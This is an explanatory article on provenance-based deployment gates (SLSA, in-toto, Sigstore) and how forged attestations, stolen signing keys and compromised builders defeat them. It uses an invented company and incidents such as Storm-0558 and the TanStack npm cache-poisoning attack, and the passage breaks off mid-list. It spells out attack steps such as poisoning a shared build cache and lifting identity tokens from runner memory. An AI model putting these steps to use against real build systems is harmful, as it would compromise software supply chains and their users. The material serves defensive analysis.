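# How forged attestations and compromised build signers defeat provenance-based deployment gates

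## What a deployment gate checks and what it has to trust

A deployment gate checks finished software before it reaches the machines that will run it. It admits or refuses an artifact, which is the file or set of files to be deployed, such as a package, a container image or the weights of an AI model. A provenance-based gate bases this decision on an attestation, which is a signed statement about an artifact. Provenance is the attestation that records which system built the artifact, from which source code and with which settings. The gate compares these entries with a policy, which lists the values its owner accepts, and admits the artifact only if they match.

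Two older attacks described in the threat overview of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) show the uses and limits of a provenance check. SLSA is an industry specification of what provenance must contain and how well the build system must protect it. In the Codecov attack, someone used leaked credentials to put a malicious file into the storage bucket where customers downloaded the company's tool. Provenance would have exposed that file, because the expected system had not built it from the expected repository. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders compromised the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour to every build. A gate that trusts the build platform has little evidence of such an attack. According to SLSA, its higher levels only make the platform harder to compromise.

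A provenance-based deployment gate always produces the same result for the same artifact, attestations and policy. Whether that result is correct depends on the signing key, the builder, the policy and the verifying software.

### One image, from commit to cluster

Alder, an invented freight company, runs a service that prices shipments. The code is in a GitHub repository, alder/pricing. When a developer merges a change into the main branch, the merge creates a commit, a fixed snapshot of the code, and starts a job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's hosted build service. The job follows release.yml, a workflow file in the same repository. It compiles the code on a fresh virtual machine and packs the result into a container image, which bundles the program with everything it needs to run.

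Software on the builder then computes the image's digest, a cryptographic hash that identifies its exact bytes. It writes and signs the provenance, then pushes the image and attestation to Alder's image registry. Later, an engineer tells Alder's cluster to run the new image. Before the cluster runs it, the gate fetches the attestation and checks it against Alder's policy.

| Entry | Field in the provenance | Value for the pricing image | What Alder's policy requires |
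|---|---|---|---|
| Digest | subject | sha256:9f2b… | The digest of the image the cluster is about to run |
| Build type | buildType | GitHub Actions workflow, version 1 | The same |
| Repository | externalParameters | alder/pricing | alder/pricing |
| Ref (branch or tag) | externalParameters | refs/heads/main | refs/heads/main |
| Workflow | externalParameters | release.yml | release.yml |
| Manual inputs | externalParameters | none | none |
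| Commit | resolvedDependencies | 4c1e… | No requirement |
| Builder | builder.id | GitHub Actions, GitHub-hosted machine | The same |
| Run | invocationId | 1187 | No requirement |

The commit and the run number mostly help investigators. Every release has a new commit, so Alder cannot list the right one in advance, and its policy accepts whatever commit the builder found on main.

SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* for version 1.0 of the specification describes ways someone can produce an unintended build on the expected platform. In Alder's case, an attacker might build from a fork of the repository or an unprotected experimental branch, run a debug workflow instead of release.yml, or pass a compiler flag that changes what the program does. In each case, the provenance accurately records the fork, branch, workflow or flag, and the gate rejects the image because that entry doesn't match the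 policy.

### The statement and its envelope

The attestation format comes from in-toto, an open framework for authenticated metadata about software, and has four layers. The predicate holds the content, here the provenance. The statement binds the predicate to an artifact. The envelope carries the signature, and a bundle groups several attestations.

In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement as a type, a list of subjects, a predicate type and a predicate. Each subject is one artifact, with one or more digests and an optional name. Verifiers match subjects only by digest, so the name "pricing" has no effect unless a policy uses it. Two sets of digests match if any one of their entries matches, so producer and verifier have to agree on which hash functions to accept. This matters because, according to SLSA's threat list, an attacker can exploit a weak function such as SHA-1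 to construct a harmless file and a malicious one with the same digest, then submit only the harmless one for review.

SLSA divides the predicate into two parts. The build definition describes the inputs, and the run details describe the particular execution. The inputs include external parameters, which a user of the platform can set, and internal parameters, which the platform sets. Verifiers must check the external parameters because an attacker can set them too. They may skip the internal ones because they already trust the platform. The list of dependencies that the build fetched is best effort even at the highest SLSA level, so the build may have fetched dependencies that aren't listed.

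The most important entry in the predicate is builder.id, because the accuracy of every other entry depends on what it identifies. SLSA defines it as representing everything and everyone that a verifier must trust to run the build and record it faithfully, including the hardware and the staff who operate the service.

The envelope contains the payload, a label for the payload's type, and one or more signatures, according to the documentation of DevGuard, a software-security tool. The payload is the whole statement, so if someone builds the pricing image from a fork and then changes the repository entry to alder/pricing, the signature no longer verifies and the gate refuses the image.

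### Signing with a stored key and signing with an identity

A digest alone would reveal whether the image's bytes had changed, but it would give Alder no evidence of who produced them. Kalu and Davis (2025) point out in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that a signature adds this evidence.

The traditional method uses a long-lived key pair. Alder generates the pair once, keeps the private key secret and installs the public key in its gate. At each release the signing software signs the payload with the private key, and the gate checks the signature with the public key. This involves very few parties, but the private key has to be stored for as long as the gate accepts its signatures, usually where an automated job can use it, and a stolen copy works as well as the original. Sigstore, an open-source signing project under the Linux Foundation, points out that a verifier also needs some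 way to establish whose key it holds, and that after a theft the owner must distribute a new key and convince everyone that it isn't the thief's.

Sigstore's alternative is keyless signing, which still uses a key pair, but only for one signature. A short-lived certificate ties the key pair to an identity that the signer has just proved. The method spread quickly, with 46 million signatures in the 13 months after Sigstore's public release in 2021, according to a count cited in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). For the pricing image, the sequence is as follows, with the certificate steps taken from Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview*.

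1. The signing client, a program running in the build job, creates a key pair in memory.
2. The client obtains an identity token from GitHub. This is a short-lived credential in the OpenID Connect (OIDC) format, which GitHub signs. It contains the repository, the workflow, the ref, the commit and the kind of event that started the run.
3. The client sends the token and its new public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. It adds a small challenge, the token's subject field signed with the new private key.
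4. Fulcio reads the issuer's name from the token, downloads that issuer's public keys and verifies the token's signature. It then verifies the challenge, which proves that the client holds the private key.
5. Fulcio issues a certificate that binds the public key to the workflow's identity: release.yml, in alder/pricing, at refs/heads/main. It copies the token's other required entries into separate fields of the certificate. Before returning the certificate it records the issuance in a public certificate log.
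6. The client signs the provenance and discards the private key.
7. The client uploads the digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. This is a public, append-only record of signing events, and it can supply a short mathematical proof that it contains the entry.

The gate then checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, traces the certificate to Fulcio's root certificate, compares the identity with the one Alder expects, and verifies the proof from Rekor. It also has to establish that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. A Fulcio certificate lasts about ten minutes, according to the certificate-management vendor Evertrust, and Alder may deploy the image a week later, so the gate needs a clock it can trust. In the first version of Rekor, the time came from the log's internal clock, and Sigstore warns in its documentation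 that this timestamp could change without anyone detecting it. With the second version, clients fetch a signed time from a separate timestamp authority, as Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains.

Keyless signing removes the key that a thief could use for months, but the gate must also trust GitHub as the token issuer, Fulcio, Rekor, the timestamp authority, and the channel that delivers Fulcio's root certificate and Rekor's public key to verifiers. That certificate and public key belong to the gate's trust root, the set of keys and identities it accepts without further proof. Fulcio issues a certificate to whoever presents a valid token and a key pair, which anyone can generate, and it never inspects the image. Malicious code that can read the token inside the job can therefore complete all seven steps itself and obtain a genuine certificate for release.yml.

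### The gate as a rule

Let *a* be the artifact, *H*(*a*) its digest and *S* the set of attestations that arrive with it. The policy defines the sets of accepted signers *K*, builders *B*, source repositories *R* and refs *F*. The gate applies the following rule.

accept(*a*) if and only if there is some *s* in *S* such that

valid(*s*, *K*) ∧ *H*(*a*) ∈ subject(*s*) ∧ builder(*s*) ∈ *B* ∧ source(*s*) ∈ *R* ∧ ref(*s*) ∈ *F*

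Here valid(*s*, *K*) means that the signature on *s* verifies and comes from a signer in *K*. For Alder, *K* contains the certified identity of release.yml on main, *B* contains GitHub-hosted machines, *R* contains alder/pricing and *F* contains refs/heads/main.

SLSA adds conditions to this minimum. The signer and builder must match as a pair, so GitHub may sign for GitHub Actions but not for Google Cloud Build. Under SLSA's *Build* guidance on verifying artifacts, the verifier also compares the build type and all external parameters with expected values, and rejects any statement containing parameters it does not recognise. An artifact passes only if every condition holds, so each added condition can only make the gate stricter.

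Every term is either a signature verification or a comparison of values, so the rule is deterministic and requires no judgement. Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026) build the same type of gate for container images in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*. They call it a deterministic acceptance predicate, and it has four terms: a valid signature, an authorised identity, a valid log proof, and a log time within the certificate's validity period.

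Because the rule requires only one passing attestation, extra attestations can never turn an acceptance into a refusal. If Alder's security team signs a statement that the image is malicious, the gate ignores it unless the policy has a separate list of forbidden digests. The rule also doesn't consider age, so last year's pricing image still passes even though it has a security hole that Alder has since fixed. Fotiou and colleagues credit their time check with preventing the replay of stale signatures, but that seems to overstate what the check currently does. It compares the log time with the certificate's validity period, both fixed at signing, so an old image that passed once will keep passing.

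The larger gap lies between a valid statement and a true one. Write true(*s*) for the claim that the builder in *s* really produced these bytes from that source at that ref. The rule never evaluates true(*s*) and has no means of doing so, because the build is over and the gate sees only its record. To get from accept(*a*) to "this image came from alder/pricing", Alder needs an extra premise:

for every *s*, if valid(*s*, *K*) then true(*s*)

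A deployment gate has to trust that the keys, machines and people behind an authorised identity have not been compromised. Fotiou and colleagues acknowledge in their security analysis that if an attacker takes over an identity the policy authorises, all four of their checks pass and the cluster admits the malicious image. The remaining safeguard is that someone reading the log may notice the signing event afterwards.

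Even a true provenance statement covers only an artifact's origin. SLSA's scope excludes code quality and producers who deliberately ship malicious software. If a developer with merge rights puts a back door into Alder's main branch, the resulting image's provenance is still accurate in every field.

### What the Build levels demand

SLSA grades how far a verifier can rely on the premise. The current specification, version 1.2, has one track of levels for builds and another for handling source code. The requirements below come from the Build track.

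| Level | Demand on the signer | Demand on isolation | What forging the provenance takes, in SLSA's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | Provenance must exist; it may be unsigned and incomplete | None | Trivial |
| Build 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance itself | None between one run and another | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| Build 3 | As at Build 2, and the signing secrets are out of reach of the build steps that users define | Runs cannot influence one another, even within one project | A vulnerability beyond most adversaries |

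Build 1 helps catch mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that never reached the official repository. Build 2 protects the artifact after the build, since nobody can alter the image or its provenance without breaking the match between them. Build 3 addresses tampering during the build, and whether Alder meets it depends on where the signing client runs. If the client runs in the same job as Alder's build scripts, any library those scripts execute may be able to reach the identity token, and Alder falls short of Build 3. Build 3 requires signing to happen in a part of the platform that the build scripts cannot access.

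Even then, the build's own code can influence the provenance. From Build 2 upwards, the platform's trusted part generates the provenance, with the one exception that the build may report the digest of its output. SLSA's threat list argues that this is harmless. A malicious build in another repository could claim the digest of Alder's genuine image, but its provenance would name the wrong repository and the gate would refuse it. The argument doesn't cover code that has got into Alder's own release job, where the provenance names the right repository and that code determines the output.

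A level also depends on the verifier's judgment. A table in the verifier's configuration maps each pair of signing key and builder.id to the highest level the verifier's owner will credit. A cautious verifier may list a builder as Build 2 even if the builder advertises Build 3, and a pair missing from the table counts as Build 1. Build 3 does not cover attacks on the platform itself, such as those by a malicious insider. For these attacks, SLSA advises choosing carefully which platforms go into the table.

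### Where gates run

SLSA describes three places to check provenance: at the registry when a producer uploads a package, on the consumer's side when they install or deploy it, and in a separate monitoring service that publishes its findings. A check at upload benefits every user of the registry but offers no protection if an attacker controls the registry, a case that a consumer-side check covers. A monitor doesn't block anything itself, so its findings matter only if a person or program acts on them.

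Binary Authorization for Borg, which SLSA cites as a case study, is a deployment gate for the cluster system that runs Google's own services. Google Cloud sells a related service, Binary Authorization, which checks container images as they enter a customer's cluster.

Outside Google, the deployment gate is usually a Kubernetes admission controller. Kubernetes starts and supervises containers across a group of machines, and it passes each request for a new workload through its admission controllers before acting on it. Kyverno is a policy engine that runs as an admission controller, and Alder's gate would be a Kyverno policy or something like it. In the prototype of Fotiou and colleagues, FluxCD watches the image registry and pulls each new image into the cluster, where Kyverno verifies the certificate and the log proof before the image may run.

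In package managers, the other large case, the registry can refuse an upload whose provenance does not fit the package's name, and the client on a developer's machine can refuse to install it. Sigstore lists Homebrew (May 2024), the Python index PyPI (November 2024) and Maven Central for Java (January 2025) among the ecosystems that have adopted signed in-toto attestations. Adoption here means only that attestations are available for some packages. A gate also requires a program that refuses packages without them.

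### Where a wrong artifact can pass

An attacker who steals a signing credential can forge provenance without running a build. Suppose Alder signs with a long-lived key and someone copies it. On his own laptop, the attacker writes a statement with the digest of a malicious image and fills in the values the gate accepts, which are alder/pricing, refs/heads/main and the GitHub builder. He signs it with the copied key, and it passes the gate's checks. With keyless signing, he would have to steal an identity token instead. Fulcio copies the repository and ref from the token into the certificate, so he can't choose them, but a token from Alder's release job already has the right ones.

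When a builder is compromised, the legitimate signer still signs its output, but that output has been corrupted. One example in SLSA's threat list involves a build cache, a store of intermediate results that speeds up later builds. A malicious build adds a false entry to the cache, an ordinary release build uses it, and the platform signs provenance with the correct repository, ref and workflow. The 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, was of this kind and produced malicious packages with valid provenance.

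A faulty policy can admit the wrong image even when the signer and builder are sound. If Alder leaves out the ref, *F* becomes the set of all refs, and an image from an unreviewed experimental branch passes with accurate provenance. An omission can be harder to notice at companies where many repositories sign through one shared workflow. The main identity in the certificate is then the shared workflow's, as the GitHub example in Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* shows, and a separate field names the calling repository. A policy that checks only the main identity accepts every repository that calls the workflow. The prototype of Fotiou and colleagues signs an SLSA provenance file, but the Kyverno checks they describe cover the certificate and the log proof; they mention provenance fields as a possible addition. An attacker who can edit the policy has an easier route, because he can add his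 own repository to *R*.

Last, the verifying software may fail to apply the rule. Fotiou and colleagues consider an attacker who replaces an image's attestation with a complete, consistent set of digest, signature, certificate and log proof from another image. The signature check can pass because nothing in the substituted set is forged. Their gate catches the swap only because it computes the digest of the image it fetched and compares that with the digest in the attestation. Without that comparison, a verifier would find a valid signature from an accepted signer and start the wrong image.

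## Forging attestations with a stolen signing key

An attacker with a copy of Alder's long-lived key can sign provenance for the digest of any malicious image. He can fill in the entries without inside knowledge because an earlier attestation from Alder shows which repository, ref, workflow and builder the gate accepts. He copies a recent commit from that attestation and makes up a plausible run number.

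In terms of the gate's rule, the stolen key *k* belongs to *K*, so valid(*s*, *K*) holds for anything he signs. The other terms compare entries in *s* with accepted values, and he chooses those entries. It follows that:

if an attacker holds some *k* ∈ *K*, then for every artifact *a* he can write an *s* that makes accept(*a*) true

Besides the key, the attacker needs a way to deliver the image. He must either write to Alder's image registry or persuade someone at Alder to deploy from another one. If he took the key from the release job, he may well have registry access too, because the same job pushes the images. GitHub has no record of a run that produced this digest, but Alder's policy places no requirement on the run number, so the discrepancy matters only if an investigator looks.

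Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli (2025), in *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs*, model how such a theft spreads using rules for MulVal, a program that derives possible attack paths. A private key is compromised if it was present on a compromised host. Any certificate signed with that key is then compromised, and any artifact that a verifier checks against the certificate counts as malicious. The rules therefore treat Alder's genuine releases as malicious along with the forged ones. This assumption is harsh but sensible at the start of an investigation, because investigators can't tell last month's genuine image from a forgery by the signature alone.

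These three rules describe a key that an attacker can copy. SLSA defines the threat more broadly, as an adversary who can "use or exfiltrate" the provenance signing key. An attacker who can only use the key can do less with it than one who has a copy.

### What each kind of theft allows

| What the attacker controls | What he can forge | How long he can keep signing |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of a long-lived key | Any statement within the key's scope | Until verifiers stop accepting the key |
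| Signing requests to a hardware-protected key | Any statement the signing service will sign | Until he loses access to the service |
| An identity token from a release job | Statements under that job's identity | Minutes, until the token and certificate expire |
| The identity provider's token-signing key | Statements under any identity from that provider | Until the certificate authority stops accepting the provider's key |
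| The certificate authority's signing key | Statements under any identity from any provider it serves | Until verifiers stop trusting the authority |

An attacker who has copied the key can use it anywhere and at any time. The attacker can wait a year, build a new malicious image and sign it then, and Alder's systems will have no record of the signature. Kalu and Davis value signatures because they can still be checked after software has passed through mirrors, company proxies and transfers to offline networks. A forged signature also passes verification after these transfers, and the operators of an offline network may be the last to learn that Alder has withdrawn the key.

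A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that holds a private key and signs inside itself, so the key never leaves. Microsoft describes protecting its token-signing keys with HSM storage, which is meant to stop anyone from reading a key out of storage, and confidential computing, which is meant to keep the key from leaking out of memory even if the surrounding process is compromised. Even with both protections, a compromised process that has permission to request signatures can request one for a false statement. The HSM usually receives only a hash of the payload, so it cannot check whether the attestation's repository entry is true.

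The attacker is still more limited than a thief who has a copy of the key. He needs a live connection for every signature, each request can leave a log entry, and he can no longer sign once Alder removes his access. He can collect many signatures in one night, but only for artifacts he has already built, since each statement must contain a digest. The conference slides *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* offer a practical test for this arrangement, which is whether an attacker who fully compromises a build job can still produce a trusted attestation. He can if Alder's release job can send any payload to the HSM. A separate signing service that writes the provenance from its own records would give him far less control over what it says.

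An attacker who steals an identity token cannot change the job's repository, ref or workflow, but he chooses the digest and the rest of the statement. Malicious code that stole a token inside TanStack's build in 2026 did not need to change the identity, because verifiers already expected that job's identity. The certificate soon expires and the attacker can no longer sign, but Alder's gate still accepts the images he signed before then.

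The identity provider is one step further up. An attacker with GitHub's token-signing key could write a token for release.yml in alder/pricing, or for any other workflow on GitHub, and Fulcio would issue a genuine certificate without the attacker ever entering Alder's systems. If he controlled Fulcio itself, he could also issue certificates for identities from Google and every other provider that Fulcio accepts. Intruders at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar gained similar control over website certificates in 2011.

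### Limiting what one key can sign

The damage from a copied key depends on how many builders use it and what verifiers accept from it. Suppose Alder has 40 repositories, each with its own release job, and all 40 jobs share one key. The pricing service's job is well guarded, but another belongs to an internal tool that nobody has maintained for two years. An attacker who breaks into that job gets the key that signs the pricing image.

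Giving every repository its own key doesn't help if the gate keeps accepted keys and accepted repositories in separate lists. With 40 keys in *K* and 40 repositories in *R*, the rule allows 1,600 key-repository combinations, of which Alder needs only 40. A thief could still use the tool's key to sign a statement that names alder/pricing. Alder would now have 40 keys to protect, and the theft of any one would be as bad as before.

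The gate has to accept combinations instead. Let *P* be a list of permitted combinations of signer, builder, repository and ref. The separate membership tests then become one:

(signer(*s*), builder(*s*), source(*s*), ref(*s*)) ∈ *P*

If *P* pairs the tool's key only with the tool's repository, the thief can forge any release of the tool but none of the pricing service. The gate must also check that each image comes from the repository expected for its name. Otherwise, the thief could submit a malicious build of the tool under the pricing image's name.

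SLSA's own pairing of signer and builder is coarser. According to SLSA's *Verifying artifacts*, a verifier usually applies the same trusted builders to all packages. This suits a hosted build platform that signs provenance for thousands of customers, but it means that one platform key covers all of them. Keyless signing narrows the scope for each job, because each certificate names a particular workflow, but the identity provider and the certificate authority now have the wide scope.

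Delegation manages these limits without requiring edits to every verifier. The owner of a top-level key signs a list of which other keys may sign for which artifacts, and verifiers need to know only the top-level key in advance. The Update Framework (TUF), a design for protecting software repositories, delegates by file path, so Alder could restrict one key to files under "pricing/". The in-toto framework delegates by step, using a signed layout that lists the steps of a release and the keys allowed to attest to each one. If Alder's layout requires a build record from one key and a test record from another, a thief with only the test key can falsify the test results but can't supply the build record.

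The layout can also require several keys to agree on one step, so that stealing one key isn't enough. These protections all depend on the top-level key, because whoever holds it can rewrite the list. Alder would rarely use that key, so keeping it offline is practical.

### Storm-0558: an old key accepted outside its scope

A limit on a key works only if verifiers enforce it, and in 2023 Microsoft's mail service failed to do so. That May and June, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used forged login tokens to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The main public accounts are Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) and the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of US officials and private experts, assessed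 that the group was affiliated with China.

The case concerns logins rather than software builds, but the mechanism is close to Alder's. A login token is a signed statement from Microsoft's identity system that a particular user has authenticated. The mail service checks the signature and opens that user's mailbox. Anyone with a signing key the mail service accepts can therefore forge a token for any user, just as Alder's attacker can forge provenance for any image.

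The stolen key dated from 2016 and belonged to the system for consumer accounts. Microsoft had intended to retire it in March 2021. But the company replaced consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It had no automated alert for ageing keys, so the 2016 key was still valid in 2023.

Even a valid consumer key should have given access only to consumer mail. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing consumer and enterprise keys at one shared address, for applications that served both kinds of account. It documented which key applied to which account, but the libraries it gave developers checked only that the signature was mathematically correct. When the mail service adopted the shared address in 2022, its developers assumed the libraries did the complete check, so they didn't add one for the key's scope.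 Enterprise mailboxes then accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.

The dates suggest that either safeguard alone could have limited the intrusion. If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, it would have been useless before the mail service acquired the flaw. The forged tokens would have opened only consumer accounts, not government mail, if the mail service had checked the scope. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that, with both safeguards missing, the group could enter essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. It compromised the 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

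The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its analysts had written for a mailbox-access log, which Microsoft sold only with a premium licence. The forged tokens looked so much like legitimate ones that investigators first suspected token theft, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices because it thought the tokens had been stolen from them. Ten days after the State Department's report, Microsoft found that a consumer key had signed the tokens.

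Unusually, no legitimate system was signing with the key after Microsoft revoked it, so the company's investigators could treat every use of it as evidence of the intruders. Alder couldn't do the same if someone stole the key it uses to sign its daily releases.

How Storm-0558 got the key is still unknown. In September 2023, Microsoft wrote that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and left the key in a crash dump, a saved copy of the program's memory. It said staff had moved the dump to a less protected network, where the group probably reached it through an engineer's account. In March 2024, Microsoft corrected this account, saying it had never found a dump that contained the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key out, but the board gave this little weight because Microsoft had no logs to support it. An unexplained theft is harder to recover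 from, because the key's owner can't be sure that a replacement won't be stolen the same way.

In 2021, the group had also stolen a login token from the compromised device of an engineer at a company Microsoft had acquired. It replayed the token to enter Microsoft's corporate network as that engineer. The signing key was more powerful because the group could use it to impersonate nearly anyone.

One of the board's recommended defences would expose a forgery even if it was signed with a valid key. An identity system can record every token it issues, and a service can look up each incoming token in that record. Google relies on this method as far as possible. Alder's equivalent would be a gate that checks with GitHub that GitHub issued this attestation for this digest. The board notes that outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins can't use this method, and Alder would have a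 similar problem unless GitHub offered such a lookup.

The board also recommends separate keys for separate customers, and Oracle's cloud already requires each customer to have its own key pair. According to *Securing our future* (2025), Microsoft has since moved its token-signing keys into hardware-based protection with automatic rotation. The hardware makes the keys harder to copy, and rotation shortens the time a stolen key is useful. Microsoft had to fix the scope error separately, by adding the missing check to its libraries.

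Storm-0558 turned to phishing almost as soon as Microsoft invalidated the key and the credentials derived from it, which suggests that the group had lost access. But a malicious container that has already passed Alder's gate keeps running after Alder withdraws the key.

### Malware signed with NVIDIA's certificates

Attackers have also used stolen keys to sign software. In early 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into the chip maker NVIDIA and leaked some of the stolen data, including two code-signing certificates and the keys needed to sign with them. Windows uses such certificates to identify the company that published a program or a driver, the software that lets the operating system control a device. Within days, researchers found malware carrying NVIDIA's signature. Threatpost lists remote-access trojans, a Windows driver and Mimikatz, a tool for extracting stored passwords.

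Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* quotes the security researcher Bill Demirkapi as saying that Windows still allowed them for signing drivers. An exception for older certificates in the Microsoft policy, quoted in Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022), lets Windows run a driver if its certificate was issued before 29 July 2015 and traces back to a supported certificate authority. The exception depends on the issue date, so a thief could sign a driver in 2022 with a certificate that had expired eight years earlier.

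For certificates issued after the cut-off, Windows accepts a signature past the certificate's expiry date only if it has a timestamp, according to IT Pro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. A thief who signs with an expired certificate can't easily meet this requirement, because an accurate timestamp would show that the certificate had already expired.

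Reports disagree about whether the exception covered both certificates. Threatpost wrote that Windows recognised both, whereas Vumetric treated the second one differently because it had expired after the cut-off. The policy depends on the date of issue, so the expiry date doesn't resolve the disagreement. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* says that certificate was valid from 2015 to 2018, so it could have been issued before or after July 2015. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* says the signed code would load into the kernel, the core of the operating system, on older Windows systems.

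Microsoft could override the exception by revoking a certificate, but Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* points out that this happens only after someone notices and reports the malware. It describes a malicious driver signed with a leaked NVIDIA certificate that has since been revoked. Before the revocation, Windows treated the certificate's age as a reason to accept it. Alder's keyless gate would have refused the signature because the gate requires a trusted signing time within the certificate's validity period.

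## A compromised builder that signs malicious output

If an attacker's code runs inside Alder's release job, the genuine signer can certify a malicious image with an attestation in which every entry is true. The attestation records which build ran, and that build did start from the main branch and produce the image. Signing with a stolen key, by contrast, leaves a gap in the records, because no run on GitHub produced the signed image.

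This is possible because an image depends on more than its source code. Suppose

*a* = build(*c*, *p*, *d*, *e*)

where *c* is the commit, *p* the build's parameters, *d* the dependencies it downloads, and *e* everything else on the machine, such as the compiler and any files the job restores from a cache. Alder's gate checks *p* and the repository and ref that *c* came from. Provenance lists *d* only on a best-effort basis and identifies *e* by little more than the builder's name. An attacker who changes *e* can change the image while every entry that the gate compares stays the same.

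Intruders at SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, changed *e* in 2020. Their implant on the build system replaced a source file with a malicious version during compilation, then restored the original. The repository stayed clean, and SolarWinds signed the altered product with its own certificate, like any other release. Provenance from that build system would have listed the correct repository and commit.

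The SolarWinds intruders had to take over the build system first, but the TanStack attacker started with only an ordinary GitHub account and never broke into GitHub.

### The TanStack attack of 11 May 2026

TanStack publishes its libraries through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Its release job needs no stored npm password. Under an arrangement called trusted publishing, npm accepts uploads from any job that presents an identity token for release.yml in the TanStack/router repository. Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote the main account of the attack on the day it happened, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it. The times below are in UTC.

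On 10 May the attacker forked the repository, copying it to his own account, and renamed the fork so that people searching the list of forks would miss it. He added a commit with about 30,000 lines of bundled JavaScript. The next morning he opened a pull request, a proposal to merge his changes into TanStack's code.

GitHub holds back some automated jobs on a newcomer's pull request until a maintainer approves them, and it did hold back TanStack's ordinary test workflow. Two other workflows ran immediately because they used a trigger called pull_request_target, which bypasses the approval. A workflow with this trigger runs with the main repository's credentials and cache. That is safe for adding a label or posting a comment, but dangerous if the workflow also runs code from the contributor's fork, a mistake that GitHub (2026) describes as the root cause of several supply-chain attacks. TanStack's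 bundle-size workflow, which measures how large the libraries are, did run such code, fetching and building the attacker's commit at 11:11.

The workflow's author had seen part of the danger and had put the measurement in a separate job that was meant to have read-only permissions. The job could still write to the cache. Its permissions restrict the token a workflow uses to change the repository, but GitHub's runner, the program that carries out each job, writes to the cache with a separate internal token.

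TanStack's jobs cached downloaded packages so that later jobs could skip the download. They computed each cache entry's key from the repository's list of exact dependency versions. The bundle-size job shared its cache with the release job and could compute the same key. The attacker's code put malicious files in the package store, and at 11:29 the job saved the 1.1-gigabyte store under the key that release.yml would look up next. Two minutes later the attacker overwrote his pull request with the current contents of the main branch, so that it showed no changes. He then closed the pull request and deleted its branch, but the cache entry remained.

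Nearly eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, and at 19:16 he merged another. Each merge started a run of release.yml on the main branch, which restored the poisoned entry. The release job had permission to request an identity token because it needed one to publish. Once the build ran the malicious files, they took the token from the runner's memory and uploaded packages straight to npm, bypassing the workflow's publishing step. In about six minutes, npm received 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages.

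Installing any of these versions started a program that collected cloud, GitHub, npm and SSH credentials and tried to infect other packages the victim maintained. According to SLSA, the attack affected more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reports in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the attack reached its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

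One link in the chain of events was still unconfirmed that day, because TanStack had not yet checked its logs to see whether the bundle-size workflow had called the caching step. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), describes the same chain, but it came out within hours of the attack and is probably based on the same investigation.

### Why an expected-builder check passed

In *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, Kurmi (2026) published the provenance of one malicious package. His company, StepSecurity, had detected the attack. Every entry he shows agrees with TanStack's timeline.

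| Entry | Value in the malicious package's provenance | Why it was true |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | GitHub-hosted machine | The malicious code ran on one |
| Repository | TanStack/router | The run belonged to this repository |
| Workflow | release.yml | The attacker never modified the file |
| Ref | refs/heads/main | A merge into main started the run |
| Run | 25691781302, attempt 1 | This was the later of the two release runs |

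Alder's gate would have accepted an image with equivalent provenance. The certified signing identity, release.yml on main, is in *K*, and the builder, repository and ref are in *B*, *R* and *F*. The digest matches because the attacker computed it from his own file. SLSA recommends that consumers check for an expected builder, not just a valid attestation, but acknowledges that this check would have passed here.

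The attestation was still false in the sense that matters to the gate's owner. Earlier, true(*s*) stood for the claim that the builder produced these bytes from that source at that ref. GitHub's machine did produce the bytes, but not from TanStack's source, which contained no malware. Each entry is true on its own, but a reader who combines them would wrongly conclude that the bytes came from that source.

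The packages contained plenty of evidence of tampering. Kurmi compared a clean and a malicious version of one package and found that the number of files rose from 101 to 124 and the compressed size from 190 to 905 kilobytes. Most of the growth came from a single 2.3-megabyte file that was missing from the package's own list of contents. Provenance does not record the number of files, the package size, or whether a file is missing from that list.

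Kurmi also found that the malware could write its own provenance. It used the stolen identity token to get a certificate from Fulcio, then wrote a statement in the usual GitHub format.

Requiring evidence about the source would not have helped either. Under SLSA 1.2, a source-control system can attest that a commit went through review and branch protection. SLSA recommends combining these attestations with build provenance, which would make it harder to get malicious code into a repository. But the TanStack attacker never merged any code. Both release runs started from ordinary merges by a maintainer, and attestations about those commits would have been accurate too.

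### The dispute over Build Level 3

According to SLSA, npm's provenance meets only SLSA Build Level 2, which doesn't require isolation between builds. SLSA was replying to a claim by Kurmi, also made in several other reports, that the malicious packages carried valid provenance at Build Level 3. If that claim were right, the attack would have defeated the highest level of the Build track.

A valid signature can't settle the matter, because the level is a property of the platform and the same statement could come from a well-isolated builder or a poorly isolated one. The test is whether the platform met the Level 3 requirements. SLSA lists three that the attack violated:

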